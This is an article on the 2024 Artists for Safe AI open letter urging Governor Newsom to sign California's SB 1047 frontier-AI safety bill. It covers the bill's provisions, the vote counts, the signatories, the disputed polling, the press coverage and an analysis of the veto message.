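# The Artists for Safe AI letter backing California's SB 1047 (2024)

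## The bill on the governor's desk and the actors' stake in AI law

More than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians published the Artists for Safe AI open letter on 24 September 2024, asking California governor Gavin Newsom to sign Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. Newsom vetoed it five days after the letter was published.

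Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill and introduced it in February 2024. It mattered beyond California because Congress had passed no significant AI law and many of the leading American developers have their offices in the state. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, described the bill as a de facto national standard. By September it had divided the AI industry, AI researchers and California's Democrats. Performers became involved after a separate dispute over the copying of their voices and faces, which had helped cause a four-month strike the year before.

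### What the bill required, and of whom

The bill would have imposed requirements on very few companies. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". Until 2027, these were models whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. A company that trained a covered model further (fine-tuning) would have counted as a developer only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation. No model had yet exceeded the $100 million threshold when the Assembly voted, according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*.

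The precautions were meant to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage also counted if they resulted from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition also covered other harms to public safety of comparable gravity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

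Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, make sure it could promptly shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the company would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether staff had followed it. The company had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request. Opponents called the shutdown provision a kill switch. It applied only to the training run and copies under the developer's control, so a company would not have had to shut down copies the public had downloaded.

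Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or "materially enabling" a critical harm. It had to record its tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

Each year from 2026, an independent auditor would also have checked every developer's compliance, and the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have signed a statement of compliance for the attorney general. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves). Companies that rent out very large computing clusters would have had to identify their biggest customers and find out whether those customers meant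 to train a covered model.

Under the bill's whistleblower section, a developer could not stop employees from taking concerns to the attorney general or the state Labor Commissioner, or punish them for doing so. The section counted contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks as employees, and it also protected warnings about models too small to fall under the bill's other rules.

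The attorney general would have enforced these rules by suing developers who broke them. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for any later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $10 million the first time and $30 million after that. The attorney general could also have sought damages and a court order. Most of these rules required developers to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law, and a catastrophe would not by itself have made a developer liable under the bill. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of developers with similarly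 powerful models.

### The August amendments and the votes

The bill was harsher in earlier drafts, but it went through ten rounds of amendment. The August amendments, which Wiener made largely in response to industry advice, changed it most. Calvin listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the groups behind the bill. Developers now had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, rather than give "reasonable assurance" against them. The attorney general could no longer seek civil penalties before there was actual harm or an imminent threat. Wiener also dropped the penalty of perjury for false certificates and the proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, whose main tasks passed to the existing Government Operations Agency under a nine-member board.

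At least one change went against the companies. The bill had earlier required developers to send their protocols and audit reports to the new regulator, but the August version required them to publish redacted copies. Calvin had an interest in presenting the bill as moderate, but what he said about the standard of care, the penalties and publication matches the final text.

Sources differ on the final Assembly vote. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), the official record, shows that the bill passed by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August. Ghaffary (2024) reported 41 to 9 that evening, as did LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill*, while Senator Scott Wiener's office announced 49 to 15. The reporters probably took the count when the bill reached 41 votes, the smallest possible majority in a house of eighty, and other members added their votes afterwards. On the official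 roll, seven of the sixteen noes were Democrats, and two Republicans voted in favour. One of them, Devon Mathis, said in the debate that "Big Tech" should play by some kind of rule, and spoke of power grids and water systems failing.

The Senate had passed an earlier version in May by 32 to 1, and it accepted the Assembly's changes on 29 August. That second vote was 30 to 9 according to the action log on FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, and 29 to 9 according to Wiener's office. The bill reached the governor at 3 p.m. on 9 September, according to the same log. Newsom had until the end of the month to sign it, veto it or let it become law without his signature.

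### Who wanted it signed

Three outside groups co-sponsored SB 1047, which in California means they formally backed the bill and helped shape it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of a San Francisco non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. Encode Justice was a youth organisation, and Economic Security California Action campaigns on economic policy and corporate power. The groups and Wiener argued that the bill required little. Wiener called it a "light touch, commonsense measure" that would write into law what the largest AI companies had already promised to do voluntarily.

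The best-known scientists who supported the bill were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. In a joint letter in August, Hinton, Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig called the bill the minimum needed for effective regulation.

A statement of 9 September, the day the bill reached Newsom, was more awkward for the industry. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed it. They wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", including wider access to biological weapons, and that companies could feasibly test for such dangers and guard against them. This answered the common objection that the bill demanded the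 impossible, and it came from people who had worked inside the companies that would have to comply. They signed as individuals, some of whom had already left, and three of the four companies opposed the bill or had serious objections to it. The bill's whistleblower section would have protected people in their position, and staff at AI companies had been asking for such protection for months. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its June analysis of the bill with a passage from an earlier open letter by current and former employees.

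Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was the exception among the four. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom in August that after the amendments the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but the company did not formally endorse it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains very large models, said a few days later that California should probably pass the bill.

### Who wanted it vetoed

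OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued in a letter to Wiener that rules for frontier models, the most capable of their time, should come from the federal government rather than a patchwork of state laws. Google and Meta also objected. Meta, which lets anyone download its Llama models, argued that the bill would discourage such open releases because a developer cannot control what others do with a copy. This objection had some basis, since the duty of care extended to modified copies of a model and the protocol had to describe how the company tested for the risks of modification. The August text eased the concern by holding a developer responsible for a harm only if its own model had materially contributed to it.

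The business associations wrote to Newsom directly. On 6 September a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) agreed that AI safety needed regulation but accused this bill of "demanding unrealistic guarantees" and of imposing liability "regardless of culpability". Both charges fit the earlier drafts better than the final bill, which required reasonable care and tied penalties to a violation. The coalition had better grounds for its complaint about the checks on cloud customers, which were in the bill and were fairly intrusive. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) wrote on 12 September on behalf of hundreds of investment firms and the companies they fund. Its main concern was startups. Hardly any startup spends $100 million on training a model, so the burden on them would mostly have been indirect, through the large models they use to build their products.

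Eight more industry and policy groups signed the letter in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, saying the bill would undercut California's lead in AI. AI experts were divided on the bill. Several prominent researchers opposed it, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Andrew Ng, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio.

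Opposition from within his own party may have mattered more to Newsom, a Democrat. On 15 August eight Democratic members of Congress from California, including Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, wrote to him opposing the bill. They argued that the science of testing models was too young to support such a law, and that developers might leave the state or withhold their models from it. The next day Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" in a statement.

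### Why performers cared about AI law

Actors had little part in this argument until September. Their own dispute over AI had started with their employers. On 14 July 2023 SAG-AFTRA, the union of about 160,000 American screen actors, broadcasters and other performers, began a 118-day strike against the film and television studios over issues including streaming pay and AI. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, said the studios had proposed to scan background actors, pay them for one day and keep the scans for use in any later project. The studios' bargaining body denied this. The settlement required studios to get a performer's consent, and to pay, before using a digital replica, a computer-made copy of the performer's voice or likeness.

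A union contract binds only the companies that sign it, so SAG-AFTRA turned to the legislature to cover other companies. On 17 September 2024 Newsom signed two bills at the union's headquarters in Los Angeles, beside its president, Fran Drescher. AB 2602 covers contract clauses that let a producer use a digital replica in place of a living performer's own work. Its two safeguards are a reasonably specific description of how the producer will use the replica and representation of the performer by a lawyer or union. AB 1836 requires producers to get consent from a dead performer's estate before using a replica of the performer, and removes exemptions that film and television had. In SAG-AFTRA's report of the signing, Drescher described the two laws as expanding the protections that members had fought for in the strike. Crabtree-Ireland said that no one should have to fear becoming "someone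 else's unpaid digital puppet".

Newsom also appeared that day at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce. Lazzaro (2024) reported in *California Governor's desk overflows with AI bills* that Newsom had signed five AI bills by then and had 38 more to decide on, including SB 1047.

SB 1047 contained no protections specific to performers. It dealt with weapons, attacks on infrastructure, conduct that would be criminal if a human did it, and dangers of similar severity, which it called critical harms. A studio that cloned an actor's voice without permission would not have violated the bill, however large the model it used, because a stolen likeness falls far short of a critical harm. Neither would a producer who replaced a crowd of extras with generated ones, since replacing workers with machines is lawful. The document mentions deepfakes only in the legislative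 counsel's summary at the front, which describes a law California already had. SAG-AFTRA nevertheless wrote to Newsom in support of SB 1047, and the artists published their own letter a week after he signed the replica laws.

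## Who produced the letter, who signed it and what it argued

### The union's letter

SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047 about two weeks before the artists published their letter. Lovely (2024) reported in *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* that the union had never before backed an AI bill not directly related to its industry. The union was following 18 other federal and state AI bills that year, most of them about replicas, deepfakes and copyright.

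Lovely had also been the first to report the union's letter to Newsom, in an article for the technology site The Verge on 11 September. The day before, SAG-AFTRA had posted a call for support on X. In the letter, the union summarised the bill as asking developers to test for and guard against disasters such as cyberattacks on infrastructure or the making of biological weapons. For its own argument it turned to different harms, writing that it "knows all too well the potential dangers that AI poses" and citing deepfake pornography made without consent and the theft of performers' likenesses. It concluded that policymakers had a responsibility to protect "our members and the public", and called SB 1047 "a measured first step".

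That is a fairly weak case for this particular bill. An actor who finds their face copied into a pornographic video has learned something about how people use AI when no law stops them, but nothing about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. SB 1047 would not have prevented the video either. The argument works better as a reason to distrust voluntary restraint, which is roughly how Jason George, an actor on the union's national board, put it to Lovely. George called performers "the canaries in the coal mine" because AI had reached their work early, so they had noticed early how much it would change.

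Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and supported the bill, thought the letter made the union sound willing to back almost any law against AI, however remote from its members' concerns. This is a little harsh, since the union did describe the bill's subject, but the reasons it gave from its members' experience would have supported many other AI bills just as well. Two women's groups, the National Organization for Women (NOW) and Fund Her, wrote to Newsom at about the same time and relied more on AI experts' warnings. NOW added that the harms would disproportionately affect vulnerable groups, including women.

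### How the artists' letter came about

Before the artists' letter, performers campaigned for the bill mostly on social media. Lovely counted at least 11 SAG-AFTRA members who had posted in support of it by 24 September, including Joseph Gordon-Levitt, Mark Ruffalo, Alyssa Milano, Sean Astin and Piper Perabo. Some of them also raised concerns about AI that the bill did not cover. The Daily Dot's *Hollywood calls on Newsom to sign latest California AI bill* (2024) quoted an Instagram video in which Ruffalo warned that AI could aid terrorist attacks, "steal jobs" and create deepfakes. SB 1047 dealt only with the first of these. Ruffalo also asked Newsom in the video not to "bow to the billionaires".

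The bill's co-sponsors were recruiting people to make videos of this kind. On a page of their campaign website, *Help spread the word!*, they asked creators and influencers to record a message of as little as thirty seconds calling on Newsom to sign, post it for their followers and tell other influencers about the campaign. They offered custom talking points, a draft script or feedback on the video. They must have written the page around the middle of September, because they told readers that Newsom had two weeks left to decide. Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group on the other side, also tried to reach a wider public, releasing an AI-generated rock song with the line "veto the chains that hold us down".

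The page is good evidence that the co-sponsors organised at least part of the video campaign. It does not show whether any of the well-known actors used the co-sponsors' scripts, and it contains nothing about an open letter.

The artists' letter went up on its own website on Tuesday 24 September. Several signatories had statements ready for reporters that day, which suggests that someone was handling the press. In a statement printed in the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024), Gordon-Levitt proposed a new motto for Silicon Valley, "Move as fast as we can while being careful not to break anything." Ruffalo, in his statement, asked for "a modicum of oversight". Joely Fisher, the union's secretary-treasurer, told Lovely that guardrails on Big Tech would not stifle innovation.

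Astin also sent Newsom a personal letter, which he published on X the same afternoon. He argued that California still needed SB 1047 despite the other AI laws because no other bill tried to regulate "the largest of the large language models" or the computing clusters of giant tech companies. The bill had a separate section on computing clusters, so Astin evidently knew its contents in some detail. He mentioned that he had recently earned a master's degree in public administration.

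It is less clear who wrote the main letter. Lovely reported that one of the signatories had written it, and took this as a sign of genuine enthusiasm. Lovely's only source for this, a person in contact with the celebrities, asked for anonymity because of the controversy around the bill. The source also said that many of the supporters had read the whole bill and had opinions on specific provisions. The claim about who wrote the letter may be true, but someone in touch with that many celebrities about one bill may well have been working on the campaign, and would then have had a reason to present the letter as the artists' own.

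Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and a critic of the bill, wrote that Encode Justice had "recruited more than one hundred members" of SAG-AFTRA to the cause, in a passage that Alexander quoted on Astral Codex Ten after the veto. Ball gave no source in the passage and used the claim to criticise the alliance between AI safety advocates and actors. Still, his figure is close to the number of signatories, and co-sponsors ordinarily look for supporters. His account differs from the anonymous source's, but both could be true, since an actor could have written the text while Encode Justice collected the names.

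On the day of the veto, the co-sponsors' joint press release, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), offered journalists interviews with the performers Ruffalo, Astin, George, Joely Fisher and Frances Fisher, to be arranged through a co-sponsor's press contact. So by the end of September the co-sponsors were working with at least these five artists, whoever had first approached them.

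The letter's wording is also a weak clue to who wrote it. *Governor Newsom's Veto on the AI Bill Was a Mistake*, an essay Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt wrote for TIME, is worded very similarly. The artists wrote that the bill passed with overwhelming majorities and that 77 percent of Californians approved of it, then asked why the governor would not sign it. The two actors made the same points in the same order and ended with almost the same question. One of them may have written the letter, or they may have reused a text they had signed or worked from the co-sponsors' talking points. Gordon-Levitt, at least, probably needed little persuading to support the bill. Alexander described him as a long-time effective altruist, part of a movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risk from AI, and noted that he is married to Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI board member.

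It remains unknown who wrote the letter, who set up the website, who paid for it, and who approached each signatory.

### Who signed

News reports on the day gave slightly different minimum counts, which do not conflict. The Los Angeles Times and MLex's *California AI safety bill should be signed* (2024) both reported more than 125 signatories. *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*, a news item that the National Organization for Women reposted, gave "more than 120 actors and producers". Five days later, the co-sponsors listed "180+ artists (primarily from Hollywood)" among the bill's supporters. More people had probably signed by then, but the co-sponsors did not tie that number to the letter and may have included artists who had backed the bill in some other way.

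Fifteen of the signatories, or about one in eight, held office in SAG-AFTRA: president Fran Drescher, chief negotiator Crabtree-Ireland, Joely Fisher and 12 members of the national board, including Astin and Rosie O'Donnell. Many of the others were ordinary members of the union. The artists' letter was therefore less independent of the union's letter than it might appear, though SAG-AFTRA as an organisation had signed only its own.

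The directors and producers who signed included J.J. Abrams, Ava DuVernay, Judd Apatow, Shonda Rhimes and Adam McKay. McKay had directed *Don't Look Up*, about people who ignore an approaching comet, and AI safety advocates had liked the film as a metaphor for their situation. The actors included Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, Pedro Pascal, Mahershala Ali, Jessica Chastain, Alec Baldwin and Ron Perlman. Fewer well-known people from music signed, but they included the songwriter Diane Warren and the musician Grimes, Elon Musk's former partner.

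Celebrities had campaigned on AI before, mostly to protect their own voices, faces and jobs. Lovely called the letter the first organised celebrity effort for AI regulation that went beyond the entertainment industry's direct interests.

### The argument, step by step

The signatories began by mentioning the replica laws Newsom had signed a week earlier and wrote that they were "genuinely grateful". But the anonymous contact told Lovely that some supporters privately felt Newsom had "played them". They suspected that he had signed the replica bills with great publicity so that people would think the actors had got everything they wanted, and that he would then veto the "big one". Others trusted him to do the right thing.

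After thanking him, the signatories wrote that SB 1047 "is not about protecting artists" but "about protecting everyone". This was accurate, since the bill contained nothing specifically for performers, and it pre-empted the suspicion that Hollywood was asking for another favour. But it also meant that the signatories could not claim authority from their own experience, as the union had from its members'. An actor's view of a bill about weapons and power grids carried no special weight, so they needed other people's expertise.

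The artists wrote that grave threats from AI "used to be the stuff of science fiction ...". They said that "billionaire opponents" dismissed these concerns as fantastical, but that many leading engineers, academics and policymakers did not. They cited the open letter of 9 September by current and former employees of AI companies, and told Newsom that SB 1047 would bring in "the safeguards these industry insiders are asking for". The employees had in fact endorsed the bill as well as warning of the risks.

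The letter's contrast between billionaires and experts was less fair, because both sides had money and expertise. Musk, probably the best-known billionaire in the dispute, supported the bill, while several prominent researchers and Democratic members of Congress opposed it.

When he spoke to Lovely, George likened Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, to the physicist in the film *Oppenheimer*.

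The letter then moved from the dangers of AI to the bill's democratic support. Deadline quoted three sentences on this: the bill had passed "with overwhelming majorities" in both houses, polling showed that 77 percent of Californians approved of it, and "Why would the Governor not sign it into law?" The first claim is reasonable because the final votes were about three to one in both houses, although the 48 votes in the Assembly came to only 60 percent of its eighty seats. The polling claim needs more examination. The question was rhetorical, but Newsom had received several long letters explaining why he should not sign.

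The artists wrote about themselves only towards the end of the letter. "Most of us are residents of California", they wrote, and "We are your supporters. We voted for you." They wanted to go on believing that Newsom would stand up for everyone and not only for "a few Silicon Valley giants". Here they were telling the governor who they were and that he could lose their good opinion, rather than arguing about the bill. "We voted for you" could not have been true of signatories who lived outside California, but the Los Angeles Times confirmed that many of them lived in the state and were vocal Democrats.

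The signatories also took care not to sound hostile to technology, saying they believed in "the dazzling potential of AI to be used for good". They asked only for realism about the risks and invited Newsom to let California set an example for the country and the world.

### Did 77 percent of Californians approve of the bill?

The number came from a poll of likely California voters that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, commissioned from David Binder Research earlier in 2024. The center's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) repeated the result on 18 September, six days before the artists used it.

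The interviewers described a proposal to make companies test their most powerful AI systems before release. If the tests showed that a system could cause "catastrophic harm to society", for example by shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons, the company would have to add reasonable safeguards. The state's attorney general could hold the company accountable if it didn't. This is a decent summary of the bill, but it includes all of the benefits and none of the objections, such as those about costs, models that anyone can download, or whether Congress should act instead. Given only this description, respondents probably saw little reason to oppose reasonable safeguards against dangers such as biological weapons.

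David Binder Research found that support rose from 77 to 82 percent after respondents heard more about the bill's core provisions, with similar levels among white, Latino, Asian American and African American voters. Two thirds of voters did not trust technology companies to focus enough on safety. The result on trust may be more useful because it does not depend on a description of the bill. The increase to 82 percent means less because the extra information came from the bill's supporters.

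The 80 percent figure in the co-sponsors' newer poll has the same weakness. YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) put almost the same description to 1,136 registered voters between 11 and 13 September, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. The sample was national, so it could not confirm anything about Californians. On the page for influencers, the co-sponsors reported the result as "80% of Americans", although the poll covered only registered voters.

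Opponents also had a poll, and its wording was much worse. The California Chamber of Commerce's *August 2024 statewide survey polling memo SB 1047* (2024) reported 28 percent of likely voters in favour, 46 percent against and 26 percent neutral. Before answering, respondents heard that the bill would create a new state agency to determine how companies could develop AI models, and that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not carrying out orders from "state bureaucrats". They also heard that "burdensome regulations" like this one might drive companies and jobs out of California.

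Much of this was misleading, since the bill's $100 million threshold excluded nearly all small startups. The American Prospect reported that the Chamber was still promoting the poll just before the final votes at the end of August. By then, Wiener had already dropped the proposed agency. The 28 percent therefore mainly measures how Californians respond to a description of a bad law. In the next question, 51 percent preferred to leave AI safety policy to the federal government and 25 percent to the states. Leaving it to the federal government was a real argument in the dispute, but respondents had just heard a list of possible problems with a state law.

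A better measure is the poll that the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, wrote with Ball after critics objected to the wording of earlier polls. According to AIPI, the questions presented the arguments of both supporters and opponents. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reported that more than six in ten voters supported the bill, and Alexander gave the exact result on Astral Codex Ten as 62 percent in favour and 25 percent against.

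The artists were therefore right that most Californians liked the idea of the bill, but they overstated how many. In the poll that one of the bill's critics had helped to word, supporters outnumbered opponents by about two and a half to one. The artists also wrote that people approved of "the bill", but the 77 percent had approved a favourable summary of it, and few of them probably knew much about SB 1047 beyond that.

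## How the letter was meant to move Newsom, and the veto

When the artists published their letter on 24 September, the decision on SB 1047 was Newsom's alone, and he had six days left to make it. He had suggested he was open to persuasion. The week before, he told the Los Angeles Times that he had not made up his mind and that with such a bill "it depends on who the last person on the call was".

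### Friends, publicity and future support

Several signatories had personal ties to Newsom and could at least expect him to notice the letter. Lovely named Hamill, Milano, Rhimes and Abrams among those who had backed him against the 2021 recall. Abrams had also given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign. Fonda had fought oil drilling alongside Newsom, and he had inducted DuVernay into the California Hall of Fame.

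Their donations mattered less. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to defeat the 2021 recall, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). One was Ron Conway, a San Francisco investor who fought SB 1047. In Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, Alexander put Conway's gift at $200,000, about six times what Abrams gave the following year.

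Publicity was probably the artists' main advantage. Most Californians liked the bill when pollsters described it, but few knew much about it, so Newsom could veto it without most voters noticing. Famous signers could bring it to the attention of people who never read about legislation. Ball later guessed that Newsom had timed the veto to fall during a San Francisco 49ers football game for "maximal public inattention". Ball offered no evidence, but if he was right, Newsom did care whether the public noticed.

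The artists also hinted that Newsom might lose their support. He could not run for governor again, but people in California politics expected him to run for president, and Democrats get money and endorsements from Hollywood. The hint was not very threatening. Lovely observed that several technology billionaires had recently moved to the right, while the biggest stars had stayed with the Democrats. Newsom therefore had more reason to fear losing the technology donors. The actors could have backed another Democrat for president, but they did not threaten to, and George told Lovely he was "a huge Gavin Newsom fan".

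### Dreamforce and the pressure for a veto

Newsom had already raised several objections to the bill. On 17 September he discussed it on stage at Dreamforce with Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive and the godfather of Newsom's oldest child. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) reported that he feared for California's dominance in AI and called some other AI bills on his desk "more surgical". The law firm Covington & Burling quoted him as expecting the chilling effect "particularly in the open source community", meaning developers who release models for anyone to download. He asked which risks were demonstrable and which hypothetical, and said, "I can't solve for everything". He also acknowledged a responsibility to address the more extreme concerns, and said he had listened backstage as two AI leaders argued for and against signing.

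The opponents were also better connected than the artists. Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) described a campaign by Meta, OpenAI and wealthy investors, who hired lobbying firms with ties to the governor. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* identified one of these lobbyists as Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant working for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Pelosi was close to Newsom too, and Lofgren had written to him separately.

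Newsom also had to consider the state budget. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told Politico that the technology industry caused the sharpest swings in California's income tax revenue. Catie Stewart, a political consultant who used to work for Wiener, thought angering technology donors would be "a scary thing" for anyone planning a presidential campaign. These were outsiders' explanations, and Newsom did not always side with the industry. That year he signed a law limiting "addictive feeds" for children over the objections of Chamber of Progress, whose members include Meta and Google.

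Some signatories had suspected that Newsom signed the replica laws to soften a veto of SB 1047. After the veto, his spokesman, Bob Salladay, defended him by pointing Politico to the AI bills he had signed, including the ones on performers' likenesses. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), published with the veto, also lists both replica laws among the bills he signed. This does not prove that he signed them to soften the veto. SAG-AFTRA had campaigned for them, and he had good reasons to sign them whatever he planned for SB 1047. But by the time the artists wrote, he had already given the union two laws it badly wanted, which made it easier to refuse a third.

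### How the press covered the letter

The Los Angeles Times story explained the bill before saying much about the celebrities. Its first three paragraphs covered the safety measures, the attorney general's role and the shutdown requirement, and it later listed the opponents and their arguments. The story was fairly balanced, although the newspaper's editorial board had endorsed SB 1047. Government Technology reprinted it for readers in public administration as *Celebrities Urge California Governor to Sign AI Safety Bill*.

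Lovely presented the letter in The Verge as a contest, beginning with "Hollywood is squaring off against Silicon Valley" and suggesting that "raw power politics" might decide the outcome. His article also explained the bill and is by far the most detailed account of the letter, but he openly sympathized with the bill's supporters. He had summed up the politics of AI as "capitalism versus humanity" in an earlier cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin, and in The Verge he wrote that Newsom had not shown the same "backbone" with big technology companies as with other industries. His facts about donations and signatories are easy to check, unlike his anonymous source's claims.

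The entertainment site Deadline illustrated its story with red-carpet photographs of Fonda, Rhimes and Pascal, quoted the letter at length and explained the replica laws. The Daily Dot introduced SB 1047 as the next bill after two deepfake laws. Readers of either could easily have mistaken SB 1047 for another measure to protect performers, although Deadline quoted the artists' statement that it was not.

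Reporters gave the letter much less attention after the veto. Politico mentioned it in one sentence of a long article about investors, Pelosi and tax revenue. Miller (2024), in *California governor sides with Silicon Valley over Hollywood*, still described the decision as a contest between two industries. This description was memorable but misleading, because the technology industry had people on both sides and the bill did nothing in particular for film or television.

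Hostile commentators mostly attacked the bill's other backers. In its summary of the veto, the newsletter From the New World linked the Center for AI Safety to donors including Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, then noted SAG-AFTRA's support in one line. Ball was more critical of the actors, writing that they knew little about catastrophic risk.

### The veto message, reason by reason

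Newsom vetoed the bill on Sunday 29 September, a day before the deadline. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but that required 54 votes in the Assembly, more than the bill had received there.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* to the Senate, Newsom (2024) began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He then objected to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", so the law could give the public "a false sense of security".

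Newsom's objection had some merit. Developers can train a small model on a larger one's output and pass on some of its abilities, and the bill would not have covered a dangerous model that cost well under $100 million to train. But Wiener had set the cost threshold to spare small companies, which the bill's opponents had spent months demanding, so Newsom was objecting to a feature designed to meet the opponents' concerns.

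He next objected that the bill ignored whether people deployed a system in a high-risk setting, let it make critical decisions or gave it sensitive data. He wrote that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This misdescribes the bill, which put duties on the company that trained a model and did not regulate its individual uses. Regulating uses would also be a poor answer to the dangers the bill addressed, since a terrorist would not follow the rules. Alexander made this point by asking whether al-Qaeda would comply with California regulations.

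Newsom also wanted better evidence. He wrote that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, apparently meaning a study of how their abilities and risks were developing. From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* quotes an earlier complaint by Lofgren that the bill had "little evidentiary basis". The lack of evidence was a more serious objection, because methods for testing models were still immature. But the bill would have produced evidence by making companies test their models and record the results.

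In his veto message, Newsom disagreed with the bill's opponents on two points. He rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve", and, unlike OpenAI, he accepted that California might well have to act alone if Congress did not. He also did not repeat his earlier worry about open-source developers.

Unsurprisingly, Newsom did not mention the artists in his formal veto message to the Senate. He accepted their main claim, that the dangers were real, and agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He did not respond to their points about the polls, the large majorities or the warnings from people inside the companies. They had ended their case for the bill by asking why he would not sign it. He answered with objections to the bill's design, a subject on which they had relied on other people's expertise.

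### Whether to believe his reasons

Many of the bill's supporters did not believe him. The computer scientist Aaronson called the explanation "disingenuous" in *Sad times for AI safety* and said nobody on either side took it seriously. The best evidence in Zvi Mowshowitz's line-by-line criticism of the message, in his newsletter thezvi, was Newsom's change of position. On 17 September Newsom had worried that the bill would discourage developers, especially in open source. Twelve days later he complained that it did not cover smaller models. He could have asked Wiener to extend the bill at any time, but there is no sign that he did. Pelosi thanked him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", although his argument implied that the state should regulate their models too.

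Other parts of the veto message are easier to believe. One participant in the prediction market *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* pointed out that Newsom was asking for regulation that covered a wider range of model sizes but a narrower range of uses. The narrower range of uses matches what he had said at Dreamforce about "surgical" bills and demonstrable risks. Ball, who had opposed the bill, thought Newsom sincerely wanted to regulate AI further.

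Newsom's actions after the veto also count in his favour. He appointed three academics, including Fei-Fei Li, to help develop safeguards. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action doubted that "anything meaningful" would result, since Li had opposed the bill. But the working group's June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. That September, Newsom signed SB 53, which put versions of these recommendations into law. He probably did want a narrower law with more evidence behind it. But SB 53, like SB 1047, applies only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, so it is much harder to believe that he vetoed SB 1047 because it left out small models.

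### The actors' reply in TIME

Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt gave a simpler explanation in TIME: "Follow the money." They wrote that technology companies and venture capital firms had hired expensive lobbyists, whose concerns about innovation Newsom then repeated. Meta and Google alone spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in the first half of 2024, although that money also covered dozens of other policies. Newsom mentioned innovation only briefly in his veto message. He did not repeat the California Chamber of Commerce's complaints about kill switches, liability or checks on cloud customers, and he rejected the argument for leaving the matter to Congress. Lobbyists may still have persuaded him to veto the bill.

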